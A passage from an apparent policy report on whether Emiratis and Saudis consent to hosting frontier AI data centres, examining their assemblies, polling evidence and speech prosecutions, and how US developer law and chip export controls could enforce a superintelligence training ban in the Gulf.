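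Published accounts of the Federal National Council's recent work contain no debate on an AI data centre. Al Bayan's *13 سؤالاً برلمانياً تحت قبة «الوطني».. والمرأة تتصدر بــ 69%* (2026) lists the subjects of all 13 questions that members put to ministers in the session that ended in the summer of 2026. Five concerned health care, and the others included old public housing, bank loans and the time children spend on school buses. None was about AI, though the questions show that members do raise problems in people's daily lives.

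The FNC came closest to the subject on 13 May, when it debated official statistics and open data. WAM reported that members wanted national rules on the use of AI tools in statistical work. The debate was about how officials should use AI rather than whether the country should host a 5 GW campus.

One member, Ahmed Al Mansouri, has spoken publicly about the campus, but he was promoting it abroad. He told a parliamentary forum in Marrakech in June 2026 that the site was a major milestone and the largest supercomputing complex outside the United States, according to WAM's *UAE proposes creation of Euro-Mediterranean and Gulf Artificial Intelligence Centre* (2026).

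Some of this silence has an innocent explanation. The FNC is a federal body, while the campus is mainly a matter for Abu Dhabi, and G42 and its partners are paying for it. The federal budget that members approved on 24 November, worth 90.1 billion dirhams or about $24.5 billion, probably contained little or nothing for the campus (Gulf News, *UAE Federal National Council approves Dh90.1 billion federal budget for 2027*, 2026). However, this division of powers keeps the country's largest AI project out of its only national assembly, and so away from the few representatives whom Emiratis elect.

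The FNC can send recommendations to the ministers in charge of AI, and they do consider them. In October 2026 the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviewed the FNC's recommendations on the Arabic language and on birth rates, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026). At the same meeting, the council discussed introducing AI agents across the federal government.

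The UAE energy ministry is drafting efficiency rules for data centres and working with private companies on ways to cut their power use, an official said in Khaleej Times' *UAE mulls technology that cuts 40% of data-centre energy consumption* (2026). FNC members will have to examine the rules if the ministry puts them into a federal bill, but may not have to if it issues them as ordinary regulations.

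A Gulf monarchy can have a stronger assembly than this. In December 2008 Kuwait's government cancelled a $17.4 billion joint venture with the American company Dow Chemical after members of its elected parliament attacked the deal. Kuwait later paid Dow about $2.2 billion in damages. Whether or not the decision was wise, elected members changed the outcome of a huge project. But an emir can take that power away, as Kuwait's did in May 2024 when he suspended the parliament for up to four years.

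### The Shura Council, open audiences and online consultation

The king appoints all 150 members of Saudi Arabia's consultative body, the Shura Council, to four-year terms. They review bills, treaties and the annual reports of government agencies, and they can propose laws. If the council and the cabinet disagree, the king decides.

The council has called on the Saudi Data and AI Authority to issue licences faster, encourage investment and set up a way to detect illegal uses of AI such as deepfakes, Okaz reported. At another session it asked the communications regulator to limit social media use by under-16s and make better use of spare capacity in government fibre networks, according to Okaz's *«الشورى» يطالب بضوابط لاستخدام منصات التواصل لمن دون 16 عاماً في السعودية*. Neither report mentions a data centre. In the first case members pressed the government to expand the industry, and there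 was no sign of a debate about whether Saudis wanted it.

Rulers in both countries also hold open audiences, often called majlises. Article 43 of Saudi Arabia's Basic Law opens the courts of the king and crown prince to every citizen and to anyone with a grievance. These audiences can work well for individual problems. A family whose land lies beside a new substation might get compensation in an afternoon, while a lawsuit could take years.

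The audiences are nearly useless as evidence of public support. Nobody publishes how many people came to complain or to praise. Attendees are also self-selected, and they have to speak in front of the man who approved the project.

The Saudi online consultation platform, Istitlaa, is more promising. Government bodies post draft laws and regulations there for anyone to comment on. In April 2025 the communications regulator used it to publish a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would govern data centres that serve foreign states and companies, and took comments for about a month. This appears to be the only time either government has formally asked the public about a law written for AI data centres.

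The consultation partly met the test of information, because anyone could read the draft before it became law. It did less well on effect, because officials could ignore the comments and had asked about the legal terms for hosting foreign data, not whether the kingdom should host it. A citizen who objected to the whole policy had no obvious place to say so. The most interested readers were probably technology companies and their lawyers.

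### Trust earned by results

The governments would say that these tests put too much weight on procedure. In their view, rulers earn trust by delivering security, good services and a rising standard of living, and people show their agreement by continuing to trust them. The official account of the FNC says the assembly's elections reflect "the mutual trust between the rulers and the citizens". Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks as the world’s most trusted government* (2026) describes a "virtuous cycle" in which people who trust their government invest and innovate more, which helps the economy. The day after OpenAI signed its November 2026 agreements in Abu Dhabi, The National's *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026) presented the emirate as proof that advanced technology and reliable government can strengthen each other.

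Political scientists call this output legitimacy, a term from the German scholar Fritz Scharpf. He contrasted it with input legitimacy, which depends on people's part in making decisions. Elected governments rely on output legitimacy too. Few voters have a view on how a central bank sets interest rates, and most accept its independence as long as prices are fairly stable.

The argument is strongest when trust is understood as delegation. A Saudi might sincerely think that the crown prince has better information than she does and should decide about AI on her behalf. If most Saudis think so, it would be rather arrogant for campaigners in Washington to tell them that their agreement does not count. The UAE's government can add that nine-tenths of the country's residents chose to move there, and that many could leave if they disliked how it was run.

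Staying in a country when one could leave is weaker evidence of support than it seems. David Hume answered a similar argument in 1748 by comparing the subject who stays in his country to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. Many foreign workers in the Gulf have better choices than that, but some have debts at home and families who depend on their wages. Emiratis would have to give up their own country. Leaving also would not protect anyone from a superintelligent system.

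A bigger problem with using past results is that no government has managed superintelligence before. A good record in building ports, airlines and hospitals is evidence that a government can build a data centre, but much weaker evidence that it can manage superintelligence. People can judge a hospital after it opens and withdraw their trust if it is bad, but with superintelligence that could be too late.

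Delegation also has to be free and revocable. When a patient leaves a decision to her doctor, this counts as consent because she can find another doctor. Whether Saudis and Emiratis have delegated this decision therefore depends partly on whether they mean what they tell pollsters.

### What the surveys asked

The largest recent study of attitudes to AI that covers both countries is by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. That averages about 1,000 per country. Participants came from online research panels and answered between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The table takes the Emirati results from KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) and the Saudi results from KPMG's Saudi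 page.

| Answer | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 65% | 62% |
| Accept or approve of AI | 86% | 84% |
| Think AI regulation is needed | 57% | 60% |
| Think the risks outweigh the benefits | 25% | 21% |

More than half of the study's respondents worldwide were unwilling to trust AI, so people in the Gulf do seem unusually positive. But the study asked about AI in general, which most people know through chatbots and tools at work. Someone can approve of ChatGPT and still be appalled by the idea of a machine that outperforms all humans. "Accept or approve" is also a weak measure of support, since people accept many things they would not have chosen.

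The interviews also took place too early for participants to approve or reject the current projects. The last ones were about four months before Stargate UAE and Humain launched, and more than a year before Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres.

The Emirati answers also raise doubts about how much people knew. Although 68% thought current safeguards were sufficient, only 41% were aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country. So at least 27% thought the safeguards were sufficient without knowing of any such rules.

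KPMG calls its respondents in the UAE "Emiratis", which is probably wrong for most of them. If the panel matched the country's residents, about 120 of its roughly 1,000 members were citizens. A result for a group that small has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, even if every answer is honest. A panel of mainly citizens would avoid this problem but provide almost no information about the foreign majority.

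The other much-quoted survey measures trust in institutions. The public relations firm Edelman, which has had Gulf governments as clients, conducts it online every year among the general population. The 2026 edition covered 33,938 people in 28 countries, about 1,200 in each, according to Gulf Today's *UAE ranks first globally in government confidence index* (2026). Edelman Trust Institute's *2026 Edelman Trust Barometer Global Report* (2026) came out in January, a month before the war.

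Edelman (2026) asked respondents how much they trusted each institution on a list to do what is right. They answered on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counts the top four points as trust. Arab News reported that 89% of Saudi respondents trusted their government on this measure.

Gulf Today's headline is misleading because the UAE's score of 80 is on Edelman's Trust Index, which averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations rather than measuring trust in government alone. The UAE's score had risen eight points in a year. China also scored 80, Saudi Arabia 73 and the United States 47.

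No published survey in either country appears to have asked about superintelligence, so for now any claim that Emiratis or Saudis support it has to rest on their answers to other questions. This is the simplest gap in the evidence to fill, and a competent pollster could do it in a few weeks.

### Preference falsification and the list experiment

Even a survey with the right question could get insincere answers. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private views under social or political pressure. The practice reinforces itself, because people who hear everyone else praise the government conclude that few others share their doubts and become less likely to voice them. Kuran used this to explain why the fall of eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many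 people who had wanted it.

A list experiment is one way to get more honest answers. Pollsters ask people only how many statements on a list they agree with, and never ask for their view on the sensitive subject itself. This example uses invented numbers.

A pollster could recruit 2,000 people in a Gulf state and divide them at random into two groups of 1,000. One group would see three harmless statements, such as "I drink coffee every day", and the other would see the same three plus a fourth, "I want my country to help build superintelligence." Everyone would report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

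| Invented result | Value |
|---|---|
| Average number of statements, group with three | 1.60 |
| Average number of statements, group with four | 2.15 |
| Difference, read as private support | 0.55, or 55% |
| Support when another sample answers a direct question | 85% |

Because chance decided who saw which list, the two groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.55 must therefore come from the fourth statement, so about 55% of the second group agreed with it, though the pollster cannot tell which people did. The 30-point gap between 85% and 55% is an estimate of how many people overstate their support when asked directly.

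This protection makes the estimate less precise. If the answers in each group had a standard deviation of 0.9 (a plausible spread for such short lists), the margin of error would be about eight points. True support could be anywhere from 47% to 63%, so the pollster could not be sure that a majority was in favour. For the sample's 120 Emiratis alone, the margin would be about 32 points.

The secrecy is also incomplete, because somebody who agrees with none of the four statements has to answer "zero", which reveals that she does not want superintelligence. Pollsters reduce this risk by choosing harmless statements so that nearly everyone agrees with at least one. People also sometimes undercount on longer lists, which would make support look lower than it is.

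### How far to believe high approval

The closest good evidence comes from Qatar, another small Gulf monarchy with a foreign majority. In *"Why Do You Ask?"* (2021), Justin Gengler, Mark Tessler and colleagues surveyed people there about their attitudes to surveys. Arab respondents generally thought well of them, which counts against the common assumption that Arabs under authoritarian rule distrust pollsters. But people's opinions of a survey's reliability and purpose affected how they took part. In separate work there, Gengler and other colleagues found that the interviewer's nationality could also change people's answers.

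So surveys in the Gulf are worth doing, but it matters who sponsors them and who asks the questions. A Saudi who thought the government was behind a poll on AI might answer differently from one who thought a foreign university was.

Marcus Tannenberg's *The autocratic bias* (2022) tests that suspicion with surveys from more than 30 African countries, in which interviewers asked people who they thought was behind the survey. In the more autocratic countries, people who named the government reported more trust in their leaders than people who thought the survey was independent. In the more democratic countries, who people thought was behind the survey made little difference. Answers to harmless, non-political questions showed no such pattern.

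Tannenberg's result suggests that some of the Gulf figures are more reliable than others. A question about trusting AI at work is not very political, so KPMG's numbers may be close to what people believe. Edelman's question about the government is the kind that produced the bias Tannenberg found. A question about superintelligence would probably fall between the two in sensitivity, and would become more sensitive if a ruler made superintelligence a national project. The result may not carry over to the Gulf, because it comes from face-to-face interviews in Africa, whereas Edelman's respondents were online.

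For *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated Vladimir Putin's support at about 80%, within ten points of the result from direct questions. They concluded that his ratings mostly reflected what Russians thought. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found a much larger gap in China in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). Support for the Communist Party was above 90% when they asked directly, but between 50% and 70% in list experiments.

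If the Saudi figure of 89% were inflated, actual trust would be near 80% with a gap like Russia's and around 50% to 70% with a gap like China's. In most of that range, a majority would still trust the government. Nobody has published the experiment that would narrow this range. But Saudi Arabia has changed quickly since 2016, and many younger Saudis like the results, so it would be a mistake to assume that people say they trust the government mainly out of fear.

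Surveys in the Gulf could show a lack of support more convincingly than they could show support, because fear may lead people to hide their opposition to something the ruler wants but gives them little reason to invent it. The finding that 57% of respondents in the UAE said AI needs regulation is therefore more convincing than the finding that 86% accept or approve of AI, though regulation is hardly a forbidden opinion there. If a future survey found that 40% of Saudis openly opposed superintelligence, the true figure would probably be at least that high.

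### What it can cost to refuse

The fear has a legal basis in both countries. The UAE's 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime sets a minimum of one year in prison for using the internet to spread false news or rumours that contradict official announcements. The minimum is two years if the post turns public opinion against the authorities or appears during a crisis or emergency. A resident who wrote that a strike had damaged a data centre after officials denied it would be taking a serious risk, even if she believed her claim was true.

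Saudi Arabia's 2017 counterterrorism law sets a prison term of five to ten years for portraying the king or crown prince in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute. Since the crown prince chairs Humain, criticism of the company could easily be treated as criticism of him. A 2007 cybercrime law allows up to five years in prison for online material that harms public order or religious values.

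Courts have gone well beyond these minimums:

- **Ahmed Mansoor**, an Emirati human rights activist, received ten years in 2018, partly for social media posts that the court said insulted the state.
- **Salma al-Shehab**, a Saudi doctoral student at the University of Leeds, received 34 years on appeal in 2022 over her activity on Twitter. Later rulings cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.
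- **Mohammed al-Ghamdi**, a retired Saudi teacher, received a death sentence in 2023 over posts and YouTube activity, although his accounts had very few followers. An appeal court overturned it in 2024, and he then received 30 years.

In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court also gave life sentences to 43 people in a mass trial of government critics and activists.

None of these cases was about AI. Many people in both countries complain about prices, traffic or bad service without trouble, and newspapers report some problems with official projects. But nobody can be sure which criticism will be punished, so a person deciding whether to criticise Stargate UAE cannot know if it is safe. Al-Ghamdi's case suggests that having a tiny audience is no protection.

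This makes the absence of protest very weak evidence of support. Open opposition has stopped some data centres in the United States, but few people in Abu Dhabi could have objected to the undisclosed site of Stargate UAE. One would expect silence whether they supported the project or opposed it.

### The Huwaitat and the land at Neom

The best-documented refusal of a Saudi megaproject happened at Neom, where Humain and DataVolt are now building a data centre. The Huwaitat tribe's traditional lands cover much of the coast there. In early 2020 the authorities began clearing villages for Neom, and Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti posted videos refusing to leave his home in al-Khuraybah. Security forces killed him there on 13 April. The government said he had opened fire on them, which his supporters dispute.

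Prosecutors then brought terrorism charges against other members of the tribe. A court sentenced three men, Shadli, Ibrahim and Ataullah al-Huwaiti, to death in October 2022, and an appeal court upheld the sentences in January 2023. United Nations human rights experts said the men had reportedly been arrested for resisting eviction. Two other members of the tribe received 50 years in prison.

The government says it has moved more than 6,000 people for Neom and offered them compensation, while activists put the number much higher. In 2024 Rabih Alenezi, a former Saudi intelligence officer living in Britain, told the BBC that he had received orders to help clear al-Khuraybah and that his superiors had permitted lethal force against anyone who resisted. The BBC could not independently verify his account.

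The clearances at al-Khuraybah are indirectly connected with the data centre. The data centre is in Neom's Oxagon zone, near the port of Duba. Al-Khuraybah is tens of kilometres further north, close to the route of The Line, Neom's planned linear city, and the clearances there began almost five years before DataVolt and Neom signed their first agreement. There is no public evidence that the authorities evicted anyone from the plot where the data centre is being built, or cleared any village to make room for computing facilities.

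Humain's data centre is therefore not on al-Huwaiti's land, but it is part of the same development, on a coast where the state has already shown how it treats people who refuse to move. Anyone in the area asked to accept a larger site would know about him.

### Better evidence that a monarchy could collect

An absolute monarchy could do a lot better than this without holding a national election. The table applies the four tests to three possibilities.

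| Evidence | Information | Safe refusal | Effect | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated anonymous survey by a foreign university, with list experiments | Good, if respondents first read about the site, its uses and its risks | Fairly good | None, unless the government promises to act on it | Would detect a change of mind but not enforce it |
| Assembly of citizens and foreign residents, chosen by lot | Very good, because members can question experts on both sides | Good, if members get the immunity that FNC members have | Depends on the ruler | Possible, if the assembly meets again |
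| Secret referendum | Good, if opponents can campaign | Good for voters, but campaigners need protection | Strong, if the ruler accepts the result | Possible, if voters can demand another |

The survey would be the cheapest option and a sensible place to start. It would probably need official permission, and a refusal would also be informative. The assembly is better suited to the UAE because it could include the foreign residents whom a referendum of citizens would leave out.

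Bahrain's experience is a warning against relying on a referendum, which looks like the most impressive evidence of public support. In February 2001, 98.4% of voters approved a National Action Charter that promised an elected chamber of parliament. A year later the ruler declared himself king and issued a new constitution without a vote. It gave an appointed chamber the same number of members as the elected one and a full share in making laws. The opposition said he had broken the promise that won its support. By most accounts the 2001 vote expressed real hope, but the voters had no way to withdraw their approval.

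The weakness of all three methods is that they rely on the monarch to keep his promise to respect a "no", and a monarch who can issue a decree can usually cancel one. Publishing the questions and the full results would make breaking that promise more embarrassing. For a stronger guarantee, somebody outside the country would need the power to stop the work if the public withdrew its support.

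## How a ban would bind Western developers and chip suppliers

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for governments to pass a law but has no legal force itself, so OpenAI would break no rule by ignoring it. A ban would matter in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh only if a legislature passed one that extended to the Gulf. The United States is the obvious candidate, because most of the developers and nearly all of the chips are American.

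US law could reach a Gulf site through the developer, which remains an American company wherever its computers are, and through the chips, which stay under US export rules after they leave the country. A ban that used only one of these routes would leave large gaps.

### A law that follows the company

International law generally lets a state regulate its own companies abroad. The U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, for example, makes it a crime for an American company to bribe an official in Riyadh.

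However, American courts assume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Ali Boureslan, an American citizen, sued the Arabian American Oil Company for discrimination after it dismissed him from his job in Saudi Arabia. In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected his claim because the law on job discrimination did not clearly apply abroad. Congress amended the law later that year to cover Americans working overseas for American companies or American-controlled foreign companies.

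A ban on training would need similar wording, covering work anywhere in the world and by any subsidiary. Otherwise OpenAI could set up an Emirati subsidiary, legally a separate company, to do the training. Congress closed a gap like this in its Iran sanctions in 2012 by making American parent companies liable for the dealings of foreign firms they control. A joint venture with a minority American stake would be harder to cover. The law would have to forbid OpenAI from lending its staff, code or models to a training run that it could not legally carry out itself.

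### What current frontier-AI laws turn on

The main American and European laws on frontier AI require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and do not ban training. But their rules on who is covered could serve as models for a ban.

| Law | What brings a developer under it | Threshold in operations | If the training happens in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in New York | 10²⁶ | Covered if the model also runs in New York |
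| California's SB 53 | Training a frontier model | 10²⁶ | Probably covered if the developer is based in California, as OpenAI is |
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties | Covered if the model is sold in the EU |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 has no express territorial limit, so it may apply outside California. By the earlier estimates, Grok 4 is above all three thresholds and the largest Falcon model is below all of them.

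The New York law counts computing used to modify a model later toward the same total as its original training. The definition does not mention where the computing takes place, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by doing half the work in Texas and half in Abu Dhabi.

Models that a company never releases are a bigger problem. A developer could train a system in Abu Dhabi, use it there for its own research and never offer it to customers in New York or Europe. New York's law would not apply, and the EU's probably wouldn't either. That gap is tolerable in a law about chatbots, but a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone sold it. A ban's coverage should therefore depend on who trains the system, as it does in California's law, and should explicitly extend abroad.

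The American penalties are also far too small to enforce a ban. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's is $1 million. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. Even that might not deter a developer that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions.

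### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the export rules. For an AI chip bound for the Gulf, they work roughly like this:

1. BIS has authority over goods made in the United States and over many goods made abroad with American technology. This includes Nvidia's best chips, although the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them.
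2. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, the destination and the user. Until November 2026 about 40 countries required one for advanced chips, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). So did companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country, wherever they operated.
3. BIS can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as security measures and regular reports.
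4. The rules continue to apply after delivery. Sending the chip from the UAE to another country is a re-export. Giving it a new user or a new use inside the UAE is an in-country transfer. Either can require new permission.
5. Some uses need a licence even when the buyer is otherwise exempt. These end-use rules traditionally covered things like nuclear and missile programmes, and now cover some computing as well.

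A ban on training could become another end-use rule. BIS could then apply it through its power over the chip, without needing power over the company doing the training.

### The chip deals of 2025

The Decoder reported that, under the framework agreed in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year and would help build equivalent AI infrastructure in the United States. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. At about two kilowatts per chip, a year's allowance would fill the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster.

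The first approvals were much narrower. In October 2025 Washington allowed exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, after the Emiratis had agreed to invest an unspecified amount in the United States, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 had to wait until 19 November, when the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised it and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

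Thirty-five thousand GB300s is a substantial number, though far fewer than either company wants. On the assumptions used earlier for Stargate UAE, they would take about 165 days to do as much computation as Grok 4's training required. Semafor reported that Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years, so its approval covered less than 9% of them.

The published conditions give little detail. The Commerce Department required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor them. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, people familiar with the deals told Bloomberg that the wider agreements included terms against diverting technology to hostile countries, but they would not describe the conditions on the chips. Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

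BIS can publish detailed conditions, as it did in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

G42 (2025) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of security and compliance measures approved under BIS guidelines, and promises to match in the United States whatever it builds at home. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's subsidiary Core42, said the system guards against physical diversion of the chips and controls access to the computers, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

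All of this is meant to keep chips and computing away from China. No published condition limits the capability of the models that approved customers may train. The secret terms could include such a limit, but neither government has mentioned one.

### The rules in force in December 2026

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of close export-control partners. It is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export-control agreements, according to a Reuters report relayed by MacTech's *Apple and other companies will have easier access to certain UAE computing* (2026). The rule, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), still requires a licence for advanced chips but exempts a list of approved buyers:

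- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these buyers may import. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, but it has no expiry date. A ban that covered only companies would therefore miss the Emirati state, which can already get American chips without a licence.

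G42 and Core42 must apply for renewed approval unless they become "U.S. companies" by the April deadline. The rule does not define the term, which could mean incorporating in an American state or selling a majority stake to an American owner. Export-control specialists had never seen such a clause and did not know whether to take it seriously, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep the approval than to restructure the companies.

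Saudi Arabia received no similar upgrade in the July rule, so nothing changed for Humain.

A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access to chips. A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them into China. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 0.3% of the computing power Epoch AI expects from the first phase of Stargate UAE.

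Three features of the November rule would be useful in a training ban. It counts linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work across several sites. It can require new permission for chips already installed if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also takes into account any restricted company for which the direct customer is training models, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

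The rule depends mainly on who is using the computing, while a training ban would also have to depend on what they are using it for. That has a small precedent too, because BIS exempted systems used only to recommend products or content to customers.

That exemption describes these recommendation systems as "SI tools", and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that SI stands for "super intelligence". A ban that used the term without defining it might cover software that recommends products in an online shop.

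### One ban, three training runs

Congress could ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations by American companies and their subsidiaries anywhere in the world, and require BIS to prohibit the use of American chips for such runs. Under the earlier assumptions, the first phase of Stargate UAE could pass that limit in about 12 days, and G42's 35,000 approved chips could do so in about 33.

If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, the ban would bind it directly, regardless of who owned the building, whether OpenAI had a lease or whether the Emirati government approved. OpenAI could still serve finished models there. To escape the ban, it would have to stop being an American company, and moving its headquarters would not be enough if most of its researchers stayed in California.

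The law would bind xAI in Saudi Arabia in the same way, and Humain's unnamed American client too.

If G42 trained a banned model on licensed American chips, the law's rule for American developers would not apply, because G42 is an Emirati company. The chip rule would apply, so BIS could refuse further shipments and treat the training as an unauthorised use of the chips G42 already has. If the April deadline led G42 to become a US company to keep its chip access, the developer rule could apply too.

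G42 would also need help from American companies. Under the 2025 plan, Oracle is one of the operators of Stargate UAE, and the law could forbid Oracle to run the job. G42 also has computing sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York, so it has property that American courts can reach. A company with no business outside the Gulf would be much harder to punish.

If G42 wanted to train a model without Nvidia's chips, buying from another American designer such as AMD or Qualcomm would not help, because their chips need the same approvals. The most likely alternative is Huawei. BIS also claims some authority over Huawei's chips, and in May 2025 it warned that using the company's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules because they were probably made with American technology. But BIS would struggle to enforce those rules against an Emirati company with a willing Chinese supplier.

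A new chip designer outside the United States would also face the November rule, which requires manufacturers to get a licence before they hand over certain advanced chips, unless BIS recognises the designer. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify for one form of recognition because of where they are based. The UAE's July upgrade put it in one of the eligible groups, so an Emirati designer would not be excluded on that ground.

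| | OpenAI in Abu Dhabi | G42 on licensed American chips | G42 on other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the ban on American developers apply?** | Yes | No, unless G42 becomes a US company | No, unless G42 becomes a US company |
| **Does the chip rule apply?** | Yes | Yes | Only if the chips depend on American technology |
| **Washington's best means of enforcement** | Courts at home | Refusing new chips and American help | Sanctions and diplomatic pressure |

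The third case is the real gap, though a fairly narrow one for now. No rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, according to EnterpriseAM, and G42 has promised to give up Chinese equipment. But G42 made that promise in exchange for American chips, and it would have less reason to keep it if the United States prohibited the use G42 most wanted those chips for.

### Enforcing the ban from Washington

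The ban would be much easier to enforce against OpenAI than against G42, because most of the evidence about OpenAI is in the United States. A prosecutor could demand the company's internal records and question its engineers under oath. The Cloud Act of 2018 also requires American technology companies to hand over data they hold abroad when criminal investigators demand it, as Semafor noted. If breaking the ban were a crime, investigators could ask Oracle for records held in Abu Dhabi. The UAE has seen that law as a threat to its control over its data, so it would probably object.

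G42's records are mostly in Abu Dhabi. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, who can visit a site only if the Emirati government allows it. Inspectors can confirm on a visit that the chips are still there, but they can learn little about what the chips are computing without records of the jobs run on them.

The November rule gives suppliers part of this work. Nvidia or a server company has to ask how the data centre checks its customers and who ultimately owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. A training ban could require suppliers to ask similar questions about large computing jobs. This would work best while the data centre still wanted more chips, because the supplier could refuse to deliver them.

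The chips already in the Gulf are harder to control. BIS has published no way to switch them off remotely. A refusal to sell more would hurt G42 only gradually, as its equipment aged and competitors bought better chips. In the meantime, 35,000 GB300s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. So the United States has the most power over a Gulf site before the chips arrive, and conditions on training would have to be in the licence from the start.

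Export rules are also easy to change:

- **January 2025:** the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences worldwide for advanced chips and controlling the parameters of some closed AI models.
- **May 2025:** the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule.
- **December 2025:** Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chips if the US government got 25% of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.
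- **March 2026:** the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).
- **July 2026:** BIS gave the UAE its improved status.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricted remote access and formally repealed the January 2025 rule.

A future president could use the same powers to stop large training runs in the Gulf within weeks, or to allow them again. Campaigners who want a lasting ban would therefore need a statute, which only Congress could repeal, not just a change to the export regulations.

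The American public has little formal say in these rules. The July rule was exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public, and BIS made it final without asking for comments. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until January 2027, two months after it took effect. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, by contrast, asked for comments on the Global AI Hub Law while it was still a draft. Americans can vote out the government that writes the export rules, but the UAE's chip approvals are weak evidence of American public support.

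### The data-centre moratorium bill

A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would link chip exports to the laws of the country receiving them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026. It would also stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a set of safeguards. The bill is separate from the superintelligence ban that Sanders announced with Representative Casar, though its findings quote the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

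Section 4 contains the export clause. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of chips and computers to any country without "comparable" laws, if the hardware is for AI data centres or for training or running AI models at scale. To be comparable, a country's laws would have to ensure that:

- the government reviews AI products before their release
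- workers and the wider public share in the economic gains
- data centres do not raise household electricity bills or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject a data centre
- data centres receive no government subsidy and create union jobs

The UAE and Saudi Arabia would clearly fail the bill's conditions currently. Neither allows independent trade unions, and residents near Stargate UAE had no vote on it. Humain's loans from the National Infrastructure Fund might also count as a subsidy. Most democracies would fail too, since few have the kind of laws the bill requires, so it would come close to a worldwide embargo on American AI hardware. It would not shut down chips already running in the Gulf, but it would restrict their transfer to new users or uses.

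The bill is very unlikely to become law soon. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, WRTV, 2026). The House version, introduced in June, had nine Democratic co-sponsors (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

Under the export clause, American chip exports would depend partly on the consent of people abroad. But those people would be consenting only to a local data center, not to superintelligence.

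The clause also requires only that a country have certain laws "in effect". An absolute monarch could quickly issue them by decree, including one that let communities reject data centres. The Secretary of Commerce would then have to judge whether a village near Abu Dhabi could really use that power, and the bill includes no method for doing so.

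## How a ban would bind Gulf governments and their companies

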